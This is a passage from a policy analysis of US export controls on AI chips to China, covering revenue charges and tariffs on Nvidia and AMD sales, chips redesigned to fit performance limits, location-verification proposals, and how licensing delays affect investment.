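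If the seller absorbs the charge, the Chinese buyer pays the same price for the same chip. The charge then does little to reduce China's computing power, unless it leads the seller to offer fewer chips.

### When factories are full

A seller may well offer fewer chips if it cannot make enough for everybody. Each H200 for China then takes the place of one that an American customer would have bought without the charge. The production cost is the same for both, so it drops out of the comparison:

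(1 − t)p − c = 100 − c

p = 100 ÷ (1 − t)

If a chip sells for 100 at home, the company must sell it for 133.33 in China to keep the same amount after a 25 per cent charge, or for 117.65 after a 15 per cent charge. Without the charge, a Chinese buyer offering 110 would be the better customer, but at either rate the company keeps more by selling at home.

Making an H200 may use capacity that could make a more profitable chip. TSMC makes Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips with the same production processes as the H200, according to *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026). If the capacity used for one H200 could instead earn a profit of 120 from newer chips, an H200 that costs 25 to make would have to sell in China for 145 to match that profit without the charge, and for 193 with a 25 per cent charge.

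The charge affects sales most when foundry capacity is short, which is also when the January rule's ban on diverting that capacity is hardest to comply with. When foundries have spare capacity, a high-margin company mostly pays the charge and keeps selling.

### How the tariff differs from a share of the sale

The 15 per cent deal applied to revenue, while the 25 per cent tariff applies to customs value, which is usually the price paid for goods when they are sold for export to the United States. The two amounts can differ, especially if one part of a company buys the chip from another part abroad before selling it to the final customer.

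For example, a company might import a chip at a customs value of 60 and sell it in China for 100. A 25 per cent tariff would be 15, which is 15 per cent of the final price. If the company later raised the Chinese price to 110 and the customs value stayed the same, it would keep the whole increase of 10. Under a 25 per cent share of revenue, it would keep 7.50 of that increase. Because the tariff is charged on the customs value, a company has a reason to declare a low value on import, although customs officers can challenge prices that related companies set between themselves.

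The importer also owes the tariff before it knows whether the sale will go through. If Beijing turns a chip away, a company that pays a share of revenue owes nothing on it, but under the tariff the company has already paid 25 per cent of the chip's customs value. This makes it risky to build up stock for China.

The Congressional Research Service points out that a chip made in the United States would avoid the tariff. If an imported chip has a customs value of 100, the company saves 25 by making it in an American factory instead. If the chip costs 25 to make in Taiwan, the company could therefore spend up to 50 making it in America without losing money by the move. This would be a strong incentive if the company expected to sell to China for years, but the H200 is an ageing product and the licences may not last.

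### Could the charge reduce research?

So far the charge has been small for Nvidia. The table compares the charge on its licensed sales, calculated at the full rate, with its operating expenses (research and development plus sales and administration).

| Period | Licensed sales to China | Charge at the full rate | Operating expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2026 | About $60 million | $9 million | $23.1 billion |
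| Quarter to July 2026 | Less than $890 million | Less than $223 million | $8.4 billion |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $600 million | About $9.2 billion (forecast) |

The sales figure for the latest quarter comes from CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. A charge of $600 million would equal about 6.5 per cent of the expenses that Nvidia (2026) forecast in August, but less than 1 per cent of the $65.3 billion profit it reported for the quarter. In the quarter before, Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development, 64 per cent more than a year earlier, and returned about $26 billion to shareholders. With that much cash left over, Nvidia is unlikely to cancel a research project because of the tariff.

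The true charge could be higher if Nvidia imported chips that it did not then sell. In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*. Dividing the $2.4 billion in sales by 600,000 gives $4,000 per chip, far too little for an H200, so most of the stored chips were probably not part of those sales. If the stored chips had passed through the United States for testing, someone would already have owed the tariff on them.

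Whether the charge takes money from research also depends on what would happen without it. At Nvidia's usual margin, the $2.4 billion of sales would bring in about $1.8 billion after production costs, or $1.2 billion after the charge as well. Nvidia would be better off with the licences and no charge. But if the government would otherwise have refused the licences, the arrangement gave Nvidia more money for research.

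The same reasoning would hold for much larger sales. Huang has estimated that China's AI chip market could be worth as much as $50 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia’s Blockbuster Sales Growth*. A 25 per cent charge on that amount would be $12.5 billion, more than half of Nvidia's operating expenses for the year to January 2026. Nvidia would owe that much only if it had gained $50 billion in sales.

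AMD is smaller, but the 15 per cent charge would still have been modest for it. The $58.5 million due on its MI308 sales equals about 1.3 per cent of its 2025 net income of $4.3 billion. A low-margin company that depended on China would be much more exposed, though it would probably stop selling there before it cut its research budget to pay the charge.

### Is the charge legal?

ECRA bans charging any fee "in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. The 15 per cent deal seems to conflict with this ban, since the companies promised money to secure licences. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told Export Compliance Daily that the legal authority for the payments was "murky" even if they were side deals outside the licensing process.

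The government can defend the tariff more easily, because customs officers collect it under a different law. Dong, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues that this changes only where a company pays, since it still has to pay in order to use the licence. The Congressional Research Service considers both readings possible. The words "in connection with" could cover a fee that another law imposes. But the tariff does not match the licences exactly, because it might reach some chips that stay in the United States and would miss American-made chips that go to China.

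That argument would be stronger if the government could point to chips for American use that are subject to the tariff. The exemptions are broad, but the proclamation defines a US data centre as one with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. A smaller commercial data centre that bought imported H200s might therefore have to pay the tariff unless another exemption applied.

The other law is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that this power includes charging money. In February 2026, the Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that an emergency law did not authorise tariffs, but it observed that Section 232 does authorise duties.

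Opponents reply that this tariff is not meant to adjust imports. The government requires the chips to enter the country and then taxes them for entering. It justifies the tariff by American dependence on foreign chips, yet exempts nearly all the foreign chips that Americans use. Supporters can answer that the tariff encourages companies to make export chips in the United States and that courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on such matters. The opponents' argument seems stronger, because a chip that enters only for a test does not increase American dependence on imports.

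The Constitution's Export Clause bans any tax or duty on "Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court has applied it to taxes on things closely tied to exporting, such as shipping documents and marine insurance, but it allows general taxes that exporters also pay. Dong concedes that the clause may not cover H20s shipped directly from Taiwan. The H200s leave from the United States. Routing them through the country gave the administration a tariff law to rely on, but it strengthened the constitutional objection to the charge.

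The government could defend the charge as a user fee, a payment for a service, but it does not appear to have done so. A user fee must bear some relation to the service provided, but this charge depends on the chips' value. Mayer Brown reports that the 2026 budget set aside at least $10 million for BIS to enforce the end-use and end-user restrictions on AI chips and related technology. The tariff on one quarter's sales could have raised 60 times as much.

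By March 2026 no court appeared to have interpreted ECRA's ban on fees, according to the Congressional Research Service. Two Nvidia shareholders had sued the company in Delaware over the deal, but they asked for access to its records and did not ask the court to cancel it. In August Nvidia still treated the tariff as a cost of any H200 it shipped under licence.

### How legal doubt affects companies

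The companies that pay the charge have the clearest complaint, but they may not want to win. If a court struck down the charge, the government could respond by refusing the licences. The chip that costs 25 and sells for 100 shows how this affects the decision to sue. With the 25 per cent charge the seller earns 50. If it wins in court it earns 75 if the licence survives and nothing if the licence goes. Let q be the chance that the licence survives:

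75q > 50, so q > 0.67

With a 25 per cent charge, even a seller certain to win the case would need to be more than 67 per cent sure of keeping the licence for a challenge to be worthwhile. With a 15 per cent charge it earns 60, so it would need to be more than 80 per cent sure. A company therefore has less reason to challenge a smaller charge. The calculation leaves out legal costs, possible refunds and other customers for the chip. A company that could easily sell its chips elsewhere would lose less if it lost the licence.

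Others could sue instead. Dong argues that anyone harmed by the licences can trace that harm to the payments, because Trump's remarks suggest that he would not have allowed the sales without them. She suggests that plaintiffs could include cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, chip designers that compete with Nvidia for manufacturing capacity at TSMC, and states such as California, which may collect less tax from Nvidia if the charge reduces its profit.

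The argument for competitors was probably easier to make about the original deal. Since January 2026, BIS has had a published policy for reviewing H200 licences that does not mention payment, so a court could cancel the tariff and leave the licences in place. A competitor harmed by the sales would then gain nothing. The state's complaint is about the payment itself, so its claim does not have this weakness.

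For now, a company has to set prices as though the tariff will last and keep the records it would need to claim a refund. It can't safely count on the refund when deciding how many chips to order. It also can't assume that the government will offer a competitor the same terms. Kendler warned that the original deal suggested a process "that may not be equitable for all companies".

### The government's stake in approving sales

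Gresser (2025), a former US trade official, objects in *‘Export control’ decisions ought to be made on ‘national security’ grounds* that the charge gives the government a reason to approve sales that might be dangerous. It could also lead officials to withhold approval for harmless sales until a company agrees to pay. Gresser sees a risk of corruption on both sides.

The revenue from the charge on a few Nvidia chips is tiny compared with the federal budget, so it seems unlikely to tempt the Treasury much. The temptation would grow if the government extended the charge to other exports. According to Gresser, BIS decided 37,943 licence applications in the 2023 financial year, covering $26.7 billion of exports. A 15 per cent charge on all those exports would raise about $4 billion a year if the sales still went ahead. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, told Export Compliance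 Daily that he expected other exporters to sue if such fees became institutionalised.

Trump replied that the H20 was "obsolete" and that China already had equivalent chips. If so, the sale does little harm, and the public may as well share in the profit that government permission creates. This defence is weaker for the H200, which is more powerful than the H20, and it does not explain why a harmless chip needs a licence. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, argued that if the sales endanger national security, the government should prohibit them rather than profit from them.

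The objection is stronger against political decisions to open a market than against routine reviews of individual applications. Tariff money goes to the Treasury, so the BIS officials who review applications do not gain from it directly. But Trump negotiated the first deal himself, before some of those officials knew about it, and he described the payment as the price of the release.

Kendler knew of no precedent for the deal. The nearest comparison may be the charge the Pentagon adds to some foreign arms sales, a practice it cut back in the early 1990s. That charge recovers part of what taxpayers spent developing the weapons, whereas the 15 and 25 per cent charges are not linked to any public spending on the chips.

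## Do companies redesign chips to fit the rules?

A chip designer can avoid the licence, its conditions and its charge by making a chip just weak enough not to need one. Nvidia did this for China after both the 2022 and the 2023 rules. AMD also made the MI308 chip to fit the limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes $800M haircut as US gov't cuts off China's AI GPU* (2025). Computer and encryption companies responded similarly to the rules of the 1990s.

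Any numerical limit gives companies a reason to design chips that fall just below it. A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 falls in the most tightly controlled category, while one with a TPP of 4,799 may not. Customers would hardly notice the difference, but it can determine whether the designer can sell the chip in China. Staying below the limit can be very lucrative. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in sales of the H20, its last chip designed to do so, for the quarter to April 2025, although a new licence requirement that month also led to a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

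### Slower connections: the A800 and H800

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a total connection speed to other devices of at least 600 gigabytes per second. A designer could therefore avoid the licence requirement by reducing only one of the two, and could choose the one that mattered less to its customers. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 by slowing the connections of its A100 and H100 while keeping their computing power.

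The table gives the main figures for the versions built for large servers. Density is performance density, or TPP per square millimetre.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Connection speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Rule that required a licence for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | October 2022 |
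| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | April 2025 |

Connection speed matters most in training, when thousands of chips work on one model and must keep exchanging results. Suppose that H100s spend 80 per cent of their time calculating and 20 per cent exchanging data. At the H800's speed the exchanges take 2.25 times as long, so the whole job takes 25 per cent longer:

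0.80 + (0.20 × 2.25) = 1.25

Engineers can reduce even this loss by having chips calculate while they exchange data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did this with a few thousand H800s, as Del Sozzo and colleagues mention. The slower connections make almost no difference for work that fits on a single chip. The H800 also lost its speed at 64-bit arithmetic, but that matters much more for scientific simulations than for AI.

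### Why BIS added performance density

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some chips below its limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. It dropped connection speed from the test, so a TPP of 4,800 alone now put a data-centre chip in the top category. This brought both the A800 and the H800 under the controls.

BIS also added the density test to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. Four chips with a TPP of 4,000 each would together slightly exceed the TPP of an H100, though each would be under 4,800. But if each chip measured 200 square millimetres, its density would be 20, far above the limit of 5.92.

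A designer can lower a chip's density by removing computing power or by making the chip bigger. Both are wasteful, because the cost of making a chip rises with its area. The H20 is about as large as the H100 but has 15 per cent of its TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues' price comparison implies that a dollar buys about twice as much TPP in an H200 as in an H20. The density test did not stop Nvidia from making a chip for China, but it made that chip much worse value for money.

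The 2023 rule also has a second, lower category for data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could ship these chips to China without a licence if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days. An A800 with 4 per cent less computing power would have dropped into this category. Nvidia went further with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 are just under the 2,400 and 3.2 thresholds. This put the chip outside both categories, so Nvidia did not have to notify BIS and wait before each export.

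The rule was not always easy to design chips for. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the connection-speed test, but the new limits in the same document do not include that test.

### Why the H20 could still run models well

BIS had limited chips' computing power and performance density, but not their memory bandwidth. Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, which mattered because running a trained model (inference) often depends more on memory bandwidth than on computing power.

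Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, which occupies 70 gigabytes. To produce each new token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the chip has to read the whole model from memory. Memory bandwidth therefore sets a ceiling on speed:

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 = 57 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 = 48 tokens per second

Generating one token with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 billion operations, two for each parameter. The H20 can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, enough for about 2,100 tokens, so its processor would be idle most of the time. The H20 is faster for a single user, even though it is the weaker chip.

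The H20's advantage disappears when it serves many people at once, because a chip can read the model once and use it for all of them. In this example, the H20 runs out of computing power at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 at nearly 300. The H100 is also more than six times as fast at reading a long prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic. These figures are theoretical limits, and real systems fall short of them.

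Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, found the same pattern when they searched for designs that would comply with the limits and compared them with an existing restricted chip. Their best designs produced tokens 27 per cent faster but processed prompts only 4 per cent faster. Designers can improve performance much more where the rules leave them free than where the limit applies directly.

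Chinese companies at first rejected the export versions, according to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025), but in early 2025 they were reportedly ordering more H20s to run DeepSeek's models. Fear of a new restriction may have prompted some of those orders.

In December 2024, BIS tried to limit China's access to fast memory by restricting exports of the memory chips. The restriction did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, as it is in the H20.

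On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two, according to Nvidia (2025). Six days later, AMD (2025) concluded that the new requirement also applied to its MI308. Because the H20's specifications had become the limit, a successor could stay below it only with slower memory and slower connections, which would remove the main reasons for buying an H20.

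### Is this innovation or compliance?

The work on the A800 was compliance, since it only reduced the A100's capabilities. It probably cost little, because Nvidia could disable part of a chip it already made. Nvidia was offering the A800 by November 2022, a month after the rule and about three months after the government first told it of restrictions. The exact cost is not public because Nvidia does not report research spending on export versions separately.

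The H20 took more work, since Nvidia had to combine much less computing power with faster memory. It launched in 2024, within months of the October 2023 rule, and reused the H100's Hopper design. One way to classify such a product is to ask whether anyone would want it without the rule. Customers outside China had little reason to buy an H20, because the H200 had more computing power and faster memory. By that test, the H20 was also mostly a compliance product, although it was useful to customers who could not buy anything better.

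Designing a new chip around the limits could lead to innovation. Ning and Wentzlaff's designs get more tokens out of a fixed amount of computing power, and some of their techniques might improve unrestricted chips too. But new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The A800 and H800 could be sold freely to China for about a year before the rules changed, and the H20 for little more than that. A company that starts a new design after one rule might not finish it before the next. Cutting back an existing chip is safer, so frequent rule changes push companies towards the least innovative kind of redesign.

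### Proving where a chip is

Companies could also add security functions that help enforce the rules. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require "chip security mechanisms" in controlled chips before export. These could include periodic checks on a chip's location, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Location verification can work by timing a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres:

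300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

A fast enough reply from the chip to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China, but does not show whether the chip is in Singapore or Malaysia. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner. The method fails if somebody copies the chip's key.

Ansari considers the software version achievable in the near term, since the H100 already has secure hardware that could hold the key. He cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, including several dozen servers. That is a trivial amount for Nvidia, but it excludes any sales lost because buyers distrust a chip that reports its location.

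More ambitious functions would limit what a chip can do. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes that a regulator issue digitally signed licences, each allowing a set amount of use. The chip would check for a valid licence at start-up, count down the allowance as it runs, and need another licence when the allowance runs out. The design relies on firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, so that companies could introduce it quickly. Ansari cites estimates that leading companies would take between 18 months and four years to develop a more secure meter built into the hardware, and that the meter would take another four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

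Work on chip security is harder to count as compliance alone, because it can also have commercial value. Cloud customers already pay for secure hardware that protects their data from the data centre's operator, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers can unlock by paying. Making a chip's keys harder to steal improves the chip for these customers as well as for the regulator. A function that only switches off smuggled chips does not benefit the buyer in this way.

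### What changed in January 2026

Companies gain nothing under the licence route that opened in January 2026 by designing a chip only for China. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security limits case-by-case review to chips that were already commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. The binding text omits that cutoff date, but its volume cap has much the same effect because a chip with no American buyers gets no export allowance.

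The summary and the binding text differ on chips that go on sale in the United States later. A company could design a chip with a TPP of 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6.4 terabytes per second, just inside the limits for case-by-case review. The summary would exclude it, but under the binding text the company could apply for a licence once it had sold the chip to American users. The chip would therefore need American buyers first, a requirement that never applied to the A800.

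The cap can also favour a stronger chip over a weaker one. If BIS judged the H20 by the same test, Nvidia could export very few, because it made the chip for China. The H200 has a large allowance, even though it has more than six times the H20's computing power.

A China-only chip could still make sense outside this route, because the cap would not apply to a chip weak enough to need no licence. Such a chip would have to stay below the 2023 limits and below the H20's memory and connection speeds, and few customers would want it if they could get an H200. The size of the market is also uncertain. In August 2026 Nvidia left data-centre computing sales to China out of its forecast for the next quarter, though CBS News reported that it did make some licensed sales there in that quarter.

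### Did the companies defeat the purpose of the rules?

Nvidia and AMD sold chips that were legal under the published limits. In 2022 BIS called its approach "calibrated" and said it did not want to interfere unduly with trade, which implies that it expected sales of chips below those limits to continue. If companies had to guess what else officials would object to, they might give up harmless sales. Following the US rules has also got Nvidia into trouble in China. According to Nvidia, China's antitrust regulator made a preliminary finding in September 2025 that the company had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them "degraded products". The regulator said this broke the terms on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company.

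The opposing view is that Nvidia used its knowledge of chips to find the gap between what the rule measured and what it was meant to prevent. One of the controls' goals was to hold back Chinese AI by cutting off access to high-end chips, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. The H800 was plainly high-end, since it had all of the H100's computing power, and BIS restricted it when it revised the rule a year later.

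This criticism is much stronger for the H800 than for the H20. The H800 gave Chinese companies nearly everything that BIS had tried to withhold. The H20 had 85 per cent less computing power than the H100, and the 2023 rule limited computing power because it is important for training. The H20 was strong at running models, a use BIS had paid less attention to. In both cases BIS could have prevented the result by setting a different limit, and a company that voluntarily held back would have left the sales to any competitor that did not.

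Writing a better limit is difficult, however. Before the 2023 rule, Bill Drexel of CNAS, another Washington think tank, said that a test of computing power alone would be simpler than finding the right combination of computing power and connection speed. But he warned that it would mean restricting weaker chips, which could include video game processors, according to the article quoting him. BIS addressed this by exempting chips with a TPP below 4,800 that companies neither design nor market for data centres. A chip's legal status can therefore depend partly on how its maker markets it. France's competition authority is now questioning whether gaming and data-centre processors are separate categories, and Nvidia has warned investors that the inquiry could affect the export controls on its gaming products.

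Ning and Wentzlaff propose limits based on a chip's architecture instead of its marketing. A gaming chip, for example, could have features that make it good at graphics and inherently poor at AI. They found that theoretical computing power is a poor guide to how fast a chip runs a language model. Adding architectural limits to a limit on theoretical computing power narrowed the range of actual performance among chips that met the same limits by up to 42.4 times. Under such a rule, a designer would gain much less by cutting one feature and strengthening another, although it would still have a strong reason to design chips just below the limits.

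## How does official discretion affect investment and lobbying?

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip, even though the chip complied with every published limit. BIS can impose such a requirement without publishing a rule by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which says that a particular product, buyer or use now needs a licence.

BIS also decides how long an application waits, whether to approve it and on what conditions. It can later revise, suspend or revoke the licence, and the buyer's government may refuse to let the chips in. A chip company has to order production months ahead, so it commits money before it knows what officials in either country will decide.

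### When it pays to build stock

Let q be the chance that both governments allow the sale. Building stock pays on average if:

q × net price + (1 − q) × resale value > cost

The net price is what the seller keeps after any charge, and the resale value is what it could get elsewhere for an unsold chip. Take a chip that costs 25 to make and sells in China for 100, of which a 25 per cent charge leaves 75. If nobody else would buy it:

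75q > 25, so q > 0.33

The company should build the chip if it thinks the chance of a sale is better than one in three. That threshold is harder to meet because two governments must approve the sale. If each has a 60 per cent chance of approving, and their decisions are independent, the chance of a sale is 36 per cent and the company should build. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of a sale falls to 25 per cent and the company should not build.

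The table shows how the threshold changes with the circumstances:

| Situation | Chance of a sale needed |
|---|---|
| No other buyer | 33 per cent |
| Another customer would pay 20 | 9 per cent |
| Another customer would pay 25 or more | Any |
| No other buyer, and the tariff is due before Beijing decides | 50 per cent |
| No other buyer, and the factory could earn a profit of 40 on another chip | 87 per cent |

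A chip made only for China is therefore much riskier than one with customers elsewhere. The tariff adds to the risk because the company has already paid it, so it loses 50 instead of 25 on a chip that Beijing turns away.

A company can limit its losses by building in small batches or asking buyers to pay in advance, although buyers who face the same uncertainty may refuse to do so. The calculation also assumes that the company can absorb some losses as long as it profits on average. Nvidia can, but a start-up that could not survive one failed batch would need much better odds.

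### The H20 write-off

The H20 had almost no resale value. Nvidia (2025) said it was designed primarily for China, and Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, told investors that the stock could not be "sold or repurposed", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market*. Nvidia first warned of a $5.5 billion loss, but the final charge was $4.5 billion, so it may have found a use for some of the materials.

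Nvidia's figures allow a rough test of its decision to build the chips. It was unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Suppose that the stock and purchase commitments it wrote off were meant for those sales:

4.5 ÷ (2.5 + 8.0) = 0.43

The chips would then have cost about 43 per cent of their selling price. There was no revenue charge at the time, so building them made sense if Nvidia thought it had more than a 43 per cent chance of selling them. That seems a reasonable bet on a chip that needed no licence and was selling well, although Nvidia had seen BIS restrict the A800 and H800 within about a year of their launch.

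Nvidia sold little of its H20 stock even after Washington changed its policy. On 14 July 2025 the company announced that the US government had assured it of licences, but officials had still issued none by the start of August, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). When the licences came, Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying. Nvidia stopped production, and about 700,000 chips intended for China sat idle, as The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reported. By late October 2025 Nvidia had sold only about $50 million of H20s under licence, according to Game Industry Library (2025), or about 1 per cent of its H20 sales in the quarter to April.

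### The H200, from approval to halt

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China. Four days later his AI adviser, David Sacks, said China was rejecting the chips because it wanted its own semiconductor industry (Eastland, 2025, *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance*).

Chinese companies nevertheless ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, which relayed a Reuters report. Nvidia asked TSMC to make more before Beijing had agreed to allow any imports. This was less risky than building H20s, because customers outside China also used the H200.

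The first US licences covered only small quantities. On 25 February 2026 Nvidia said it had earned nothing from them and didn't know whether China would allow any imports, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. In the six months to July, Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for unsold H200s and purchase commitments, and it blamed Beijing for its failure to sell everything Washington had licensed. The charge was less than a tenth of the H20 write-off, as one would expect of a chip with other customers, though Nvidia may also have committed less money to it.

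Sales then rose sharply. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products to China, about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Hopper includes the H200, but Nvidia did not say how much of the total came from that chip (Financial Express, 2026). The full $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each.

Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by November, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. About 600,000 more were still stored in Hong Kong, and would be worth about $16 billion at $27,000 each. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so shipping the chips there lawfully would have required a US licence. CNA did not identify the owner of the stored chips, who bears the loss if Beijing never lets them in.

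On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The announcement came a day after BIS released its remote-access rule and a week after Huang, the leading advocate of sales to China, left the company. Members of Congress were also pressing for tighter controls, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. Any of these, or Beijing's import restrictions, could have contributed, but the timing is not enough to establish which did.

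Chinese demand has moved towards products that need no US licence. CNA reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. The card is less powerful than an H200, but buyers do not have to wait for BIS approval. The orders were worth about 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the October quarter, though some may not become sales.

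### How long do licences take?

BIS must decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the president. It has nine days for an initial review, and other agencies then have 30 days to make a recommendation. The countdown pauses only in a few circumstances, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average processing time of 62 days for 2025, when the agency processed about 30,500 applications. The average was 38 days in 2023 and 60 days in 2024, so nearly all of the increase came before the present administration took office. Critics compare the 2025 average with the 2023 one, for example in a July letter to BIS published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). BIS says a 43-day government shutdown also slowed its work in 2025.

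The average processing time is nevertheless a poor guide to the backlog, because it covers only applications BIS has finished processing. If BIS decides 90 applications in 30 days each and leaves 10 others undecided for 400 days, its average processing time is 30 days, but the average wait so far across all 100 is 67 days. The annual report does not include the number of pending applications. In August 2025, one US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades, according to Malay Mail.

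Companies report much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed 31 exporters between January and March 2026, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry. Of those that gave review times, 56 per cent reported an average above 180 days, and only 22 per cent reported an average within the legal limit. The median was 210 days for companies that named China as a main market and 135 days for the others, but the second group had only seven companies.

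Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, surveyed 31 companies for the US-China Business Council in July and found that 66 per cent had licences pending for at least three months, and 31 per cent for one to two years. The council's members want faster licensing, and companies with long delays have more reason to reply, so the results do not show how long a typical application takes. They do show that some large exporters wait far longer than the law allows.

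A staff shortage causes part of the delay. BIS has lost 101 employees, or 19 per cent of its workforce, since 2024, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. It had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016 despite its growing workload, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025).

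Current and former employees also blame the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler. They told NPR that he was screening every application himself because he feared making wrong decisions, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026). Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026 and helped write the CSIS survey report, attributes the delays to mixed signals about whether the government wants to restrict sales to China or promote them. A person familiar with the agency's operations told Bloomberg that closer political control had not caused a backlog, and that companies had submitted 15 per cent fewer applications in 2025.

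Delay affects investment even when BIS eventually approves the sale, because chips usually lose value as newer ones appear. If the price fell by 2 per cent a month, a chip worth 100 today would be worth about 78 after a year. The seller would keep 59 after a 25 per cent charge and would need a 42 per cent chance of a sale to justify building the chip, compared with 33 per cent without the delay.

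In the CSIS survey, 85 per cent of companies said they now allowed for licensing delays when planning sales. A fifth were restructuring their business to avoid certain controlled products, and several had stopped pursuing some opportunities. Licensing delays also affect data centre developers that rely on borrowed money. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that licence timing can affect a project's completion, its revenue and the value of its collateral.

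Other governments often decide licence applications faster than BIS. In the first quarter of 2026, Britain closed 66 per cent of standard applications in its new licensing system within 20 working days and 92 per cent within 60, according to the *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). But British officials may receive fewer difficult applications, so the comparison does not show how quickly BIS could decide on an AI chip for China.

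### One-year licences for factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory-chip makers, have large factories in China. These factories used to receive American chipmaking equipment under standing permissions called validated end-user authorisations. BIS published its decision to revoke these authorisations in September 2025, and annual licences have replaced them.

An annual licence is a weak basis for investment in a factory, where equipment takes years to pay for itself. Suppose that the government has a 90 per cent chance of renewing the licence each year, independently of earlier decisions. The chance of five renewals in a row is:

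0.9⁵ = 0.59

A company that needs five years to recover the cost of new equipment therefore has a 41 per cent chance of losing its licence before then, even though each renewal looks fairly safe. It can stockpile spare parts to keep existing machines running, but the parts would not help it expand the factory or introduce a new production process.

Part of the purpose seems to be to discourage that kind of investment. BIS described the old permissions as a loophole and says it now controls the capacity and technology level of Korean- and Taiwanese-owned factories in China. Short licences let officials regularly check whether a factory has stayed within those limits, but they also make sales less predictable for the American companies that supply the equipment.

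### Why access to officials is valuable

Companies can also try to influence the officials who make these decisions, which may use some of the money and management time that could otherwise go to innovation or compliance.

The potential return on lobbying is very large. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that H200 sales to China could reach $10 billion a year if Beijing accepted the chips, according to Eastland. If production costs and the government each took 25 per cent of that revenue, $5 billion would remain. Increasing the chance of approval by one percentage point would then be worth $50 million a year.

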